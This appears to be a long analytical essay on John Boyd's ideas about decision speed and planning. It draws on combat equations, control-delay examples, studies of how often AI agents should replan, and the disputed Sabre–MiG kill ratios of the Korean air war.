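The part of Boyd's argument that holds up is that a plan describes the world as the planners saw it when they wrote, and some of that world changes afterwards. The rate of change varies widely. A tide table printed in January is still accurate in December, while a report of an enemy column's position may be useless within the hour.

Detail makes a plan more fragile. If a plan depends on 10 independent assumptions, each 95 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. With 30 such assumptions, it falls to about 21 per cent. This is a better argument against elaborate plans than anything in Gödel, and it suggests making plans depend on fewer assumptions.

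Boyd went further and claimed that continued efforts to improve a picture from the inside "will only increase the degree of mismatch". That is too strong. A staff officer can improve a plan by rereading it and fixing an error, such as two columns scheduled for the same road at the same hour. However, he cannot learn from rereading it that the enemy moved last night. How often planners need to make new observations depends on how quickly the things they rely on can change.

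### Opponents and false pictures

An opponent can make a commander's picture of the situation wrong much faster than chance would. Boyd distinguished several ways to do this. Ambiguity leaves the commander with competing impressions of what is happening, deception gives him a false one, and novelty confronts him with something he has never met. For Boyd, part of the art of success was to appear to be "an unsolvable cryptogram".

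Boyd gave the example of a defence against a fast armoured attack. The defenders arrange their positions to look like fixed belts of strongpoints, so that enemy scouts report a familiar pattern. They thin out some sectors and strengthen the neighbouring ones, and the attackers then drive into a corridor of ambushes.

Opponents do behave like this, in war and in many other contests. But Boyd's ambush is itself planned. Somebody has to choose the sectors, position the guns and rehearse the shift from one posture to the other, so an opponent's skill at deception may be a sign of good planning.

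Deception also works best on people who respond to what they see. Boyd lists the baited retreat among the Mongols' methods and recommends it for the defence he proposes. Troops pretend to flee and draw the enemy into a larger force that is waiting. An officer with strict orders to hold a ridge until noon is hard to bait, while a quick and opportunistic one may give chase within minutes. An active opponent is therefore a reason to distrust new information as well as old plans. Boyd's premise supports checking a plan against events, but not abandoning it whenever events seem to contradict it.

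### Reorienting sooner and the case for drill

Because orientation affects where people look, people with a wrong picture of the situation can miss the evidence against it. If the general at the river is sure that the north bridge is almost unguarded, she may glimpse soldiers in the woods and assume they are sentries changing over. She needs a way to find out that she is wrong, and telling her to notice sooner doesn't give her one. Boyd recommended probing the enemy to test what they were really doing.

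Reorienting sooner gives her a newer picture, but it is a better one only if the new information is sound. If the information is poor, acting on it quickly leads to earlier mistakes. Boyd quoted Napoleon as saying that a commander needs a cool head and "should not allow himself to be confused by either good or bad news". Napoleon wanted the commander to give each impression its proper weight relative to the others, which takes at least a little time.

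In some emergencies, people do better not to reorient at all. Before an airliner takes off, the crew calculate a speed called V1 from the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather. If an engine fails below V1, the pilot brakes. Above V1 there may be too little runway left to stop, so the pilot continues the take-off on the remaining engine. At V1 the captain takes their hand off the throttles, to remove the temptation to abort. An airliner at 140 knots covers about 140 metres in two seconds. Even a pilot with excellent judgement does better to follow the rehearsed plan, because spending those two seconds weighing the options could easily turn a manageable failure into a crash.

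Boyd might have claimed this case as an example of implicit guidance and control. Early in "Patterns of Conflict" he also praised having "a variety of responses that can be applied rapidly". But other people chose this response long before the flight, based on stated assumptions, and the pilot succeeds by not reconsidering it. The drill works because engineers could list the likely engine failures and test the answers to them, whereas a human enemy would study the drill and look for ways around it.

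### Late answers and collapse

Van Creveld's image of a chess player who gets one move for every two of the opponent's shows how moving faster could decide a contest. The scholar's mate, a quick checkmate that beginners learn to prevent, takes White four moves. Black normally has three replies to stop it, but only one if White moves twice each turn. Black would also be at a disadvantage in a longer game, because White could threaten a piece and capture it before Black could respond.

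The chess comparison makes the premise look stronger than it is in some ways. In chess every move takes the same effort, both players see the whole board, and neither gets tired. Boyd thought of combat as a continuous flow of action and counteraction, and contrasted it with a "discrete move/countermove game".

When opponents don't take turns, it is less obvious that being late leads to collapse. Suppose an attacker changes the situation every 12 hours, and the defender's headquarters needs 18 hours to respond to each change. If the staff handle the changes strictly in order, their first response comes 18 hours after the change it addresses, their second 24 hours after, and their fifth 42 hours after. Boyd called this sort of backlog overload, and it could well end in paralysis. But if the staff skip to the newest change each time they finish a response, the delay never exceeds 24 hours.

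The answers are still late, but a late answer can be useful. An order to attack a village the enemy left yesterday achieves nothing, but an order to destroy the only bridge on his route is useful if it arrives in time to be carried out before he crosses.

Boyd listed the last part of the process as uncertainty, doubt, mistrust, confusion, disorder, fear, panic and chaos. Price (2023), in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, argues that the order is deliberate, and that each state is harder to recover from than the one before and leads to the next unless something stops it. Price infers this mainly from how carefully Boyd chose his words. Yet in the passage about Gödel and the flight tests, Boyd put self-deception and indecision between confusion and fear, and finished with discouragement and despair. Both lists run from mild to severe, so Price is probably right about what Boyd had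 in mind. But neither list is evidence that real armies follow this path. Troops in doubt may also rally, withdraw in good order or stay doubtful for years.

An opponent in a strong position may not need to respond. If a garrison holds a hilltop fort with a well and six months' food, its best policy is to stay on the walls, even if the besiegers move camp every night and feint at a different gate each morning. Chess players call a similar position a fortress. The weaker side moves a piece back and forth between safe squares, and the stronger side cannot break through however long it manoeuvres.

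Boyd knew of an answer to this, though he did not state it as a condition of his argument. His notes on Napoleon describe threatening an enemy's supply lines to isolate him and make him fight in bad circumstances. He also repeated Sun Tzu's advice to attack cities only as a last resort. On this view, a quick attacker has to find something the defender cannot do without. Even then, the speed that matters depends on the defender's stocks. If a fort holds six months' food, cutting the road a few days sooner makes little difference.

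A larger army may lose several rounds and still have reserves when the attacker is exhausted. Boyd's list of blitzkrieg campaigns includes failures in Russia and North Africa, and he admitted that an attacker who must keep shifting his strength finds it hard to keep up the pace and also keep his forces together. Price adds that insurgents may hold the initiative while moving more slowly than their enemy, because they intend to outlast him.

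So the premise needs three qualifications. The slower side faces the chess player's predicament when it has to respond, its late responses are of little use, and the quicker side can keep going until the slower one breaks.

### Mission command and shared intent

Boyd opened "Organic Design for Command and Control" with recent American failures, including the evacuation of Saigon and the abandoned attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. He complained that institutions always responded with more sensors, computers and satellites. He thought people who already understood one another could coordinate with far fewer messages.

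Boyd's model was the German army of the Second World War. In his description, a German subordinate and his superior made a kind of contract. The superior stated what he wanted to achieve and let the subordinate choose the method. The subordinate could object that the task was impossible or that he lacked the means, but once he had agreed, his actions had to serve the superior's purpose. Armies now call this mission command.

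Boyd saw that contracts between pairs of officers would not coordinate a whole army. He relied on the *Schwerpunkt*, the focus of the main effort, to do that. If everyone knows which division is making the main attack, a neighbouring commander with guns to spare knows whom to support without asking.

When an order passes through four headquarters and each spends three hours writing its own detailed version, it takes 12 hours to reach the troops. A one-sentence statement of the commander's intent can reach them in minutes, provided they know how to act on it.

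Officers can manage without detailed orders because of what they did in the preceding years. Boyd quoted General Günther Blumentritt, who wrote in 1947 that the German method presupposed officers with "exactly the same training during the long years of peace". Blumentritt was praising his own profession, but this claim is plausible, because shared understanding comes from schools, exercises and long acquaintance, which are all forms of preparation. An organisation that only discards its plans will not become adaptable, because its people will have neither detailed orders nor the preparation to manage without them.

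Blumentritt also wanted officers to have "the same way of thinking, identical speech", which is hard to reconcile with Boyd's demand for variety. People who think alike seldom misunderstand one another, but they tend to overlook the same things. Boyd had a better proposal, which was to put people with different skills through the same range of changing situations together, so that they would learn to understand one another without becoming alike. He did not say how much shared experience is enough, or how an organisation with high staff turnover could manage it.

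A detailed plan can also move a large group quickly. A hospital can declare a major incident with one prearranged phrase, and hundreds of staff go to their assigned posts because planners worked out the details beforehand. If the emergency resembles the one in the plan, this will usually be faster than having hundreds of people interpret the director's wishes. Shared intent works better when staff can't follow the plan, for example because their assigned posts are flooded.

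Commanders who share a purpose also need someone to allocate scarce resources. If three battalion commanders each sensibly decide to use the only ferry, somebody above them has to choose who gets it. Boyd accepted this. He wanted commanders to decentralise tactics but set aims and allocate resources centrally, and he wanted senior officers to watch closely what was happening below them.

One of Boyd's examples, taken from van Creveld, is Yeshayahu Gavish, an Israeli general in the 1967 war. Gavish visited his subordinates' command posts and listened in on their radio networks. By his own account, he once corrected an "entirely false" impression of the battle at a brigadier's headquarters, which he could not have done through trust alone.

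### What Boyd wanted from a plan

Boyd still expected commanders to plan. "Plan" is one of the headings in his pattern for successful operations, and he made it the job of senior commanders to "sketch flexible plans".

Boyd approvingly quoted Pierre-Joseph de Bourcet, an eighteenth-century French general, who advised that "a plan ought to have several branches". Bourcet wanted a commander to mislead the enemy about the main effort and then switch to a second or third branch before the enemy had time to consider it. Branches make the switch quicker, because the staff have already done much of the thinking.

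Boyd also credited Napoleon with plans that had variations, each matched to a probable or possible enemy action. Napoleon sent spies and cavalry in directions chosen beforehand to confirm or rule out his guesses. This is very close to a set of branch plans with triggers. The general at the river could have done the same on Monday by having engineers survey the ford as well as the bridge, and deciding then to use the ford if scouts found more than a hundred soldiers near the bridge. Her quick decision on Wednesday night would then have needed little improvisation.

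Boyd condemned the "fixed recipe", which he listed among harmful ways for people to interact and defined as "disconnected from environment, but connected to some formality". He thought even Napoleon came to rely on recipes. Napoleon used loose skirmishers and surprise as a young general, but as emperor he sent dense columns against strong positions, and his army suffered terrible casualties.

In a lecture to Marine officers in *Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd (1989) mocked books on crisis management for their checklists, which he said nobody could remember. When some people wanted to use his own briefing as a checklist, he told them to "burn the son of a bitch". Airline pilots solve the memory problem by reading the checklist from a card. Boyd's contempt for checklists makes sense when fighting an enemy who adapts, but much less sense when dealing with an engine fire.

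Boyd was just as worried about a force that reacts quickly but without coordination as about a rigid one. In "Organic Design" he wrote that variety and rapidity without harmony and initiative lead to confusion, disorder and finally chaos, while harmony and initiative without variety and rapidity lead to rigid uniformity. A plan that everybody knows is one of the easier ways to supply the harmony.

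Boyd gave no rule for how many branches to prepare, and his five premises do not settle the question. If three events matter and each can go two ways, there are 2³ = 8 combinations. With ten such events there are 1,024, more than any staff will write plans for. Planners have to pick the few branches that are most likely, or where improvising would do the most harm, and rely on people's ability to adapt for the rest. Most of the practical argument is over how many branches to plan for and which ones.

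The U.S. Marine Corps has a separate manual on the theory of planning, *MCDP 5* (1997), which is about how to prepare for action when the future is uncertain. It rests on the same philosophy of manoeuvre warfare that Boyd helped to spread. Boyd would have agreed with its warnings against forecasting too far ahead, planning in more detail than conditions justify and treating a plan as a script for both sides.

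But the manual separates conceptual planning, which settles aims and the broad scheme, from the detailed planning of schedules and loads, a distinction Boyd did not make. An amphibious force has to pack its ships so that what it needs first comes off first, and nobody can improvise that on the beach. Even a force that expects to change its scheme after landing needs an exact loading plan.

The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Planning* cites "Destruction and Creation" in its endnotes, alongside Klein's work on decisions. Because planners have difficulty criticising a plan they have just finished, the notes also recommend bringing in an experienced officer from outside the team. This is a practical application of Boyd's warning about looking inward. A headquarters can do it in an afternoon, and the recommendation doesn't need a theorem to support it.

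The U.S. Marine Corps has also kept its formal procedures. On 30 January 2026 it amended *Marine Corps Planning Process*, including the appendix on operation plans, operation orders and their attachments.

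## When faster decisions help and when they do harm

Boyd never worked out how large a lead over the enemy has to be, or how much accuracy a commander should give up to get one. Others have quantified parts of the problem using combat equations, the mathematics of feedback, and simulated agents that must choose when to revise a plan. In each case, speed helps up to a point and then does harm.

### A combat model with decision cycles

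In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for two forces shooting at each other. Each side loses troops at a rate equal to the number of enemies multiplied by the effectiveness of each one. If B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red troops, and b and r are their effectiveness, then:

dB/dt = −r × R

dR/dt = −b × B

The two sides are therefore evenly matched when b × B² = r × R². Because the size of each force is squared, a force half the size of its enemy needs troops four times as effective to match it. The terms b and r combine the quality of command with everything else that makes a soldier effective.

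Ahern, Zuparic and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying warfighting functions in mathematical modelling*, split each side's effectiveness into a physical part, for weapons, and an organisational part, which they calculated from the side's decision cycles. They modelled these cycles with the Kuramoto-Sakaguchi model, which describes how coupled oscillators, such as metronomes on a shared board, fall into step or stay a fixed distance apart. Each decision maker is represented by a point moving round a circle, which stands for a continuous OODA loop. Each decision maker has a natural speed but also tries to keep level with colleagues and to stay a chosen angle ahead of the enemy, and these aims can conflict.

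The organisational part of a side's effectiveness is:

O × (1 + sin D) / 2

O measures how well a side's decision makers are coordinated with each other. It is 1 when they are all at the same point on the circle and 0 when they are spread evenly around it. D is the angle by which the side's average position leads the enemy's. If neither side leads and both are fully coordinated, each has a factor of 0.5.

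If Blue leads by 30 degrees, its factor is (1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75, because the sine of 30 degrees is 0.5. Red is 30 degrees behind, so its factor is (1 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.25. With equal weapons, each Blue soldier is three times as effective as each Red one. Because a force's strength grows with the square of its size, Blue can match a force √3 (about 1.7) times as large, provided it keeps the lead throughout the fight. If Blue's coordination drops to one-third, however, its factor also falls to 0.25 and the advantage disappears. A lead helps most at 90 degrees and no longer helps at 180, because the points move round a circle and a side that gets too far ahead starts to fall behind.

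In their first simulations, Ahern and colleagues gave each side 21 decision makers, 2,100 troops and identical weapons. Blue had a strict hierarchy, while Red had a looser network with many more links. When Blue aimed to be 45 degrees ahead and Red aimed for 30, Blue won. When both aimed for 90 degrees, the lead passed back and forth between them. Red's decision makers were naturally a little quicker, so Red led at the start and did enough early damage to win.

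The researchers then let losses affect command. In one version, a side that lost troops became less able to keep up with the enemy's decisions. Blue again aimed for 45 degrees against Red's 30 and was narrowly winning for most of the fight. But Red's denser links kept its decision makers better coordinated, and Red overtook Blue and destroyed it. In another version, a side that lost troops tried harder to get ahead. With both sides aiming for 90 degrees, Red tried so hard to get ahead of Blue's cycle that its own coordination collapsed, and it lost its fighting power as a result.

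Too much attention to colleagues can be just as damaging. In a scenario where most troops began in reserve, far from the fighting, stronger links among Blue's decision makers helped bring the reserves forward. With Red's internal links switched off, Blue did best when the strength of its own links was about 0.6 on the model's scale. When the strength rose above 1, Blue began to lose because its front-line commanders kept pace with the rear and fell behind the enemy.

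In the largest scenario, Blue spread 13,750 troops over 50 connected positions, and Red concentrated the same number in five. Blue could win by moving its reserves quickly, even if its weapons were slightly less lethal than Red's. But Ahern and colleagues add that a force that can keep making its weapons more lethal will eventually beat an agile opponent.

Ahern and colleagues openly acknowledge that they chose a formula that assumes a lead in the decision cycle helps, so none of these results is evidence that such a lead wins battles. Changing the plus sign to a minus would give the slower side the advantage, and the simulations would be equally tidy.

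Modellers also choose the size of the advantage. In *Mathematical Modelling of Decision Cycles in a Competitive Environment with Neutral Parties*, McLennan-Smith, Kalloniatis and colleagues (2022) used (2 + sin D) / 2 in a related model. A lead of 30 degrees then gives factors of 1.25 and 0.75, a ratio of five to three instead of three to one. They acknowledge that validating any of these models is difficult. Someone would have to measure D in a real headquarters, where people observe, decide and act all at once.

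The models are more useful for working out what follows if a lead does help. In them, a side can lose by pursuing the lead too hard, which Boyd's slogans about tempo do not suggest. *Adversarial decision strategies in multiple network phased oscillators* (Zuparic, Angelova and colleagues, 2020) adds a third group, Green, that is not trying to get ahead of anyone. Blue also ends up behind Green when it tries to stay too far ahead of Red.

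### Correcting on old information

The decision makers in these models always know the enemy's current place in its cycle. Real decision makers work from reports that are already out of date, and that delay can make a sensible correction harmful.

Suppose a woman is taking a shower that is 10 degrees too hot. At regular intervals she turns the tap to correct the error, and she overdoes it slightly, by a factor of 1.2. Let x(t) be the error in the water leaving the tap at time t. If the water reaches her at once, then:

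x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 × x(t)

The error goes from 10 to −2, which is a little cold, then to 0.4, and soon it is too small to feel. If the water instead takes one interval to travel through a long hose, she is correcting the error of one interval ago:

x(t+1) = x(t) − 1.2 × x(t−1)

She still turns the tap just as often and just as hard. The table shows both cases, plus a third in which she has the long hose but corrects only a quarter of the error each time. With the long hose, the error has been 10 for two intervals when she starts.

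| Interval | No delay, factor 1.2 | Delay of one interval, factor 1.2 | Delay of one interval, factor 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | −14 | 5 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −11.6 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.0 | −10.1 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 0.0 | −25.5 | 0.2 |

With the delay and the larger factor, the water swings between too cold and too hot, and the swings keep growing. Her first turn of the tap was nearly right. Her mistake is to turn it again because the water reaching her is still 10 degrees too hot. A commander makes the same mistake if he reinforces a flank based on a two-hour-old report, then reinforces it again because the next report, also two hours old, doesn't include the troops he has just sent.

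The longer the delay, the smaller the corrections have to be. With no delay, the error dies away for any factor between 0 and 2. With a delay of one interval the factor must be below 1, and with a delay of two intervals it must be below about 0.62.

Faster decisions can do harm when their effects are delayed. Suppose the woman with the long hose corrects the tap by 0.8 of the error each time, which works. She then grows impatient and adjusts it twice as often, still by the same factor. The hose is the same length, so the delay now lasts two of her shorter intervals, and 0.8 is too large. The water starts to swing. She has shortened her decision time, but not what Brehmer called the information delay.

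She could make smaller corrections, or wait to feel the effect of each one before making the next. She could also keep track of corrections she hasn't felt yet. If the water feels 10 degrees too hot and she knows her last turn lowered the temperature by 12, she can work out that the water now leaving the tap is 2 degrees too cold. In Boyd's terms, good orientation can partly make up for late observations. But this only works if she understands how the tap behaves and nobody else in the building has just turned on the hot water.

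### How often to reconsider a plan

Even someone with up-to-date information has to choose how often to stop and reconsider. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this choice in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, using Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles. Holes worth points appear on the grid and vanish after a while. A software agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes, but planning a route takes time the agent could spend moving.

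Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which carried out a whole plan before making another, with cautious agents, which reconsidered after every step. They varied how quickly the holes came and went. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better, because the cautious ones spent their time reviewing plans that were still good. The cautious agents tended to do better when the world changed quickly, because they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared.

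Researchers have recently returned to the question with language models, which can write out a plan before acting. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) had Meta's Llama 3.3 model play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, 100 times at each of several planning frequencies. The model scored highest, 0.379, when it planned every four steps, compared with 0.349 when it planned at every step and 0.343 when it never planned. Planning every four steps also took less text than planning at every step. The model produced 11,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per game when it planned every four steps, about 38,800 when it planned at every step and 560 when it never planned.

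Crafter pauses while the model plans, so the extra planning took no game time. Paglieri and colleagues attribute the lower score mainly to instability, because an agent that keeps making new plans keeps changing course. They found some support for this in a second task, where the agent had to navigate a network it could only partly see. The agent that planned at every step was the most likely to go straight back to where it had just been, though agents that never planned also doubled back often.

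The differences in Crafter are small, and Llama 3.3, released in 2024, is far weaker than today's models. The best planning frequency also depends on the model and the task. On the network task, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the task was too easy for it to need more planning.

Telling the models to plan only when necessary did not work, because they tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. Paglieri and colleagues took a model about one-ninth the size, showed it examples of games with occasional planning, and then let it learn by trial and error. It scored 0.387 with about 1,700 tokens per game. Agents seem to need practice to learn when to reconsider.

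Other researchers have found that replanning at every step is best. *PilotRL* (2025) reports that a language-model agent's success rate fell by 14.96 per cent and its routes grew longer when it updated its plan every five steps instead of every step. However, the agent had learned the task while updating its plan at every step, which probably put the slower schedules at a disadvantage.

An experiment with a simulated robot helps to explain the disagreement. In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a controller push a T-shaped block into position. It succeeded on an average of 33.7 out of 64 tasks when it replanned at every step, and on 16.8 when it replanned every four steps. When it replanned every four steps but searched four times as long for each plan, using the same total computation as replanning at every step, it succeeded on 34.2.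 Zhang and colleagues thought of this comparison only after seeing their results, so it needs repeating, but it suggests that replanning less often can work just as well if more computation goes into each plan.

They also tested triggers, such as replanning when the block strayed from its predicted position. No trigger clearly did better than a timetable copied from a different task. Most of the triggers' advantage over random timing seems to have come from replanning early in each attempt, which a timetable can also do. Triggers can still save effort. In *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots that requested a new plan only when their progress signals indicated a need made between 0.2 and 2 requests per attempt, compared with 57 to 110 for robots that checked every five steps.

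### When the world does not wait

In Crafter and the pushing task, a plan takes effect before anything else can change. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) instead used three video games that moved on at a fixed rate whether or not the agent had finished thinking. An agent that planned at length scored 0.92 out of 1 when it had plenty of time and 0.05 when it had the least. In one game, it steered a snake into a wall because its plan was based on where the snake had been when the agent started thinking.

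A reactive agent, which always answered before the game moved on, coped well with time pressure. But its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones, because it grabbed whatever was nearest and walked into traps. Wen and colleagues then ran two models side by side. One planned continuously, while the other chose each move using the latest observation and whatever the planner had written so far. The pair scored 0.58 under the greatest time pressure and 0.50 on the hardest games, well above either agent alone. This is fairly direct evidence that combining planning with quick reactions helps, though only in simple games.

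Fresh information also has to arrive in time to be useful. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on versions of Snake and Frogger that paused while it reasoned, and it lost at least 97 per cent of its reward under high time pressure. Training it in games that kept running raised its score in Snake from 0.02 to 0.55 under the highest pressure. Also showing it new observations while it was still reasoning raised the score from 0.56 to 0.94 under moderate pressure, but only from 0.55 to 0.60 under the highest. When they also started the training slowly and sped it up in stages, the score under the highest pressure rose to 0.85. Armies and fire brigades often teach drills in the same way.

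*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) measures the share of time a model's current decision is right as new text arrives. Two models, Luna and Terra, answered about a second faster when they skipped their written reasoning. Terra remained accurate and its score rose to 55.5 per cent, but Luna's accuracy without time limits fell by 46 percentage points and its score dropped to 30.9 per cent. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, used a fighting game and simulated trading to show that the best balance between speed and accuracy also varies by task.

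Sometimes an agent cannot replan fast enough to keep up with change. *Optimal Planning in a Dynamic World* (2026) examines route-finding among moving obstacles. If a route takes longer to compute than it stays valid, an agent that simply replans may never leave its starting point. On the harder maps, this was already a danger in many cases, even though planning took only milliseconds. The paper's solution is to compute routes in advance for any starting time, so that the agent has a valid one whenever it is ready to move. In this setting, very fast change is a reason to prepare more.

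### The conditions under which speed pays

Whether a faster decision is a better one depends on at least five things.

| Condition | Speed pays when | Speed does harm when |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of change | The situation will be different before a slower decision takes effect | Little has changed, so each review uses up time and finds nothing |
| Quality of observation | New reports are accurate enough to improve the decision | Reports are mostly noise, or an opponent has planted them |
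| Delay | The effect of one action is visible before the next | People correct again before the first correction shows up |
| Cost of switching | Changing course takes little time or effort | Each change moves people, cancels work or breaks up coordination |
| Reversibility | People can undo a mistake cheaply | A mistake is permanent and a short wait would have revealed it |

Rapid change is a reason to act sooner, but it also makes reports go out of date sooner. A two-hour-old report is good enough against an enemy who moves once a day but nearly worthless against one who moves every two hours. Against the faster enemy, a commander may gain more from faster reports than from faster decisions.

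Switching plans can be a mistake even when the new plan is better. Suppose it takes three hours to redirect a brigade, and the new route would save one hour of marching. Each switch then loses two hours. A commander who always switches to the fastest route, ignoring the time it takes to redirect the brigade, could spend the whole day redirecting it.

None of these experiments varied how easily an agent could undo a mistake, so the argument for the last condition relies on reasoning. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the enemy will cross a certain bridge tonight. Blowing it up gains her 10 points if they come and loses her 8 if they don't, because her own army needs the bridge. If she acts at once, she can expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 points. If she waits an hour, her scouts will know for certain, but an enemy who is coming has a one-in-five chance of getting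 across first. Waiting gives her an expected 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 = 4.8 points, so she should wait.

Now suppose she can stop the enemy just as well by removing the bridge's planks, and putting them back would lose her 1 point. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 points, and she should not wait for the scouts.

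## The Korean air war as evidence for the loop

The combat models are built on the assumption that a lead in the decision cycle helps. Boyd's followers have most often cited the air war over Korea as evidence from real fighting. By the US Air Force's count, F-86 Sabre pilots shot down about ten MiG-15s for every Sabre they lost, although the MiG climbed and accelerated better. Boyd argued that this was because the Sabre let its pilot get through the loop more quickly.

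The Air Force had a more ordinary explanation at the time. Robinson quotes the final report of its Far East command, which credited better tactics, experienced and aggressive pilots, and better guns and gunsights.

### Boyd's comparison of the two fighters

Boyd went through the comparison in a 1989 talk to Marine officers. The transcript is in the same volume as Osinga's *Introduction to The Essence of Winning and Losing*. Boyd said the MiG was the more manoeuvrable aircraft on the usual measures. It climbed, accelerated and sustained turns better, and in some conditions it could also turn more sharply for a moment.

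He thought those measures left out the Sabre's bubble canopy and hydraulic controls. The canopy more than made up for the MiG being smaller and harder to spot, and Boyd compared the controls to power steering. If a MiG attacks from behind and the Sabre pilot turns right and keeps turning, the MiG can win. If he instead flies what pilots call a scissors, turning right, flipping left and then flipping right again, the MiG lags a little at each reversal until it slides out in front of his guns.

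The historian Kenneth Werrell never mentions the loop in his lecture *Air Superiority in Korea*, but he also lists better visibility and quicker changes of manoeuvre among the Sabre's advantages. He adds that the Sabre had a working defroster, while the MiG's did not work well. A fighter diving from 40,000 feet into humid air could frost over.

So Boyd was right about the aircraft, but it is less clear how much of the kill ratio their differences explain. In a 1977 interview he put the ratio at about 11 to 1. He did not think better training could fully account for it, so he attributed the rest to the canopy and the controls. If the true ratio was much lower, there is much less for those differences to explain.

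### The shrinking ratio

Robinson has collected the later estimates, which come from Walter Kross, an Air Force officer who challenged the military reformers in 1985, and from the historians Werrell, Douglas Dildy and Warren Thompson (writing together), and Thomas McKelvey Cleaver.

| Estimate | MiGs destroyed per Sabre lost | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, wartime | About 10 | None |
| Kross, 1985 | None given | 4.9 up to December 1952; 20 in the last six months |
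| Werrell, 2005 | 8.2 | 13 in 1953 |
| Dildy and Thompson, 2012 | 5.8 | 1.4 against two elite Soviet divisions; 9.1 against all other MiG units |
| Cleaver, 2019 | 1.1 to 1.5 | None |

Kross's two figures already imply an overall ratio well below 10 to 1. By Werrell's monthly averages, Sabre pilots made about a third of their claims in the last seven months of the war. If a third of the kills came at 20 to 1 and the rest at 4.9 to 1, the overall ratio was about 6.5 to 1. Kross linked the jump to the departure of the Soviet pilots in January 1953. That date is doubtful, because Robinson describes a withdrawal that began only after Stalin died in March.

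Robinson is a critic of Boyd, but his 2021 book accepted the ratio of 10 to 1 and used the loop to explain it. Hankins wrote to him in July 2023 that the number was almost certainly wrong, and Robinson published a correction. He now leans towards the bottom of the range and describes the Sabres' overall result as only slightly better than the MiGs'. Brown's *Opportunity Lost* (2021) accuses him of using evidence selectively in the book, so his figures are worth checking against other people's. POGO, a Washington watchdog group, shares the suspicion of military spending held by Boyd's fellow reformers, but its *Reforming America's Overhyped Airpower* also questions whether the air war was one-sided.

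### How each side counted

According to Cleaver, by 1952 the Air Force accepted gun-camera film as proof of a kill even if nobody had seen the MiG explode or crash, or seen its pilot eject. A Sabre that got back to base did not count as a combat loss, even if it was too damaged to fly again. Both rules raised the kill ratio. Cleaver compares the number of MiG kills to the body count in Vietnam, because commanders' success depended on it. Dildy and Thompson trust logistics records more, since supply officers have to account for missing aircraft regardless of propaganda.

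The kill ratio depends heavily on which losses are counted. *North Korean MiG-15 at the Chinese Aviation Museum*, an unsigned article from Weapons and Warfare, is a weak source but lays out the categories clearly. It estimates that 608 MiGs went down in combat. The Air Force says MiGs shot down 78 Sabres, which gives a ratio of 7.8 to 1. Another 14 Sabres crashed from battle damage or ran out of fuel after a fight, and 12 disappeared in combat for unknown reasons. Including them lowers the ratio to 5.8 to 1. The article then counts one aircraft for each of the 138 Sabre pilots killed, captured or missing, which lowers the ratio to 4.4 to 1. That probably overstates losses to MiGs, because Sabre pilots were also lost to ground fire and engine failure.

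Both sides exaggerated their kills. Werrell reports that Sabre pilots claimed about 800 MiGs, while the Soviets and Chinese claimed 860 Sabres, roughly four times as many as the Air Force lost from all causes. He thinks nobody will ever reconcile the claims. One way to avoid the exaggeration is to compare only the losses each side admitted. The Soviets and Chinese admitted losing about 540 MiGs, and Werrell puts American losses in air combat at about 100 Sabres. That gives a ratio of 5.4 to 1, close to Dildy and Thompson's figure, though it leaves out North Korean losses.

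Some historians suspect that the Air Force disguised combat losses as accidents. The Russian historian Igor Seidov finds it odd that the Air Force blamed the enemy for only about half of its missing Sabres. But even if MiGs had destroyed all of the roughly 210 missing Sabres, the loss of 540 MiGs would still give a ratio of 2.6 to 1. Cleaver's even lower estimate can be right only if the Air Force hid the loss of many more aircraft or if a great many of the 540 MiGs were lost in accidents. Werrell looked for signs of a cover-up and found none. A ratio of about five to one is therefore more believable than either ten to one or near equality.

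Michael Napier, another historian whom Robinson cites, rejects the official ratio but refuses to replace it. Sabres fought only MiGs, while the MiGs also fought ten other types of aircraft, including the B-29 bombers they had come to stop. If a MiG shot down a B-29 and a Sabre then shot down the MiG, the ratio would count the MiG but not the B-29. Napier instead compared all air-to-air losses and found near parity between the United Nations' fighters and the Soviets', with more American success against Chinese pilots.

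The two sides also had different aims, and a kill ratio doesn't measure whether either side achieved them. The MiGs forced the B-29s to give up daylight bombing, a serious achievement for an air defence force. Interviewed by Tedeschi in *Korea, the First Jet War*, Cleaver called American supremacy the biggest misconception of the air war. But he also credited the Sabres with keeping enemy aircraft away from the battlefield, without which he thinks the United Nations would have lost.

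### Other reasons the Sabres won

Dildy and Thompson's kill ratios are the hardest figures to reconcile with Boyd's explanation. The Sabres' ratio was 1.4 against elite MiG units and 9.1 against ordinary ones, although both flew aircraft with the same cramped canopy and slow controls. Aviation History's *F-86 Sabre vs MiG-15* (2014), a review of their book, attributes the MiGs' worsening results more to differences between pilots than to the aircraft. Werrell likewise concludes that the Americans won because their pilots were more experienced, better trained and more aggressive.

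The Soviet rotation system widened the difference. The Soviets replaced whole divisions at once, while the Americans replaced pilots one at a time. In early 1952 the inexperienced 97th and 190th divisions took over from the elite 303rd and 324th, so the new pilots had no veterans beside them to learn from.

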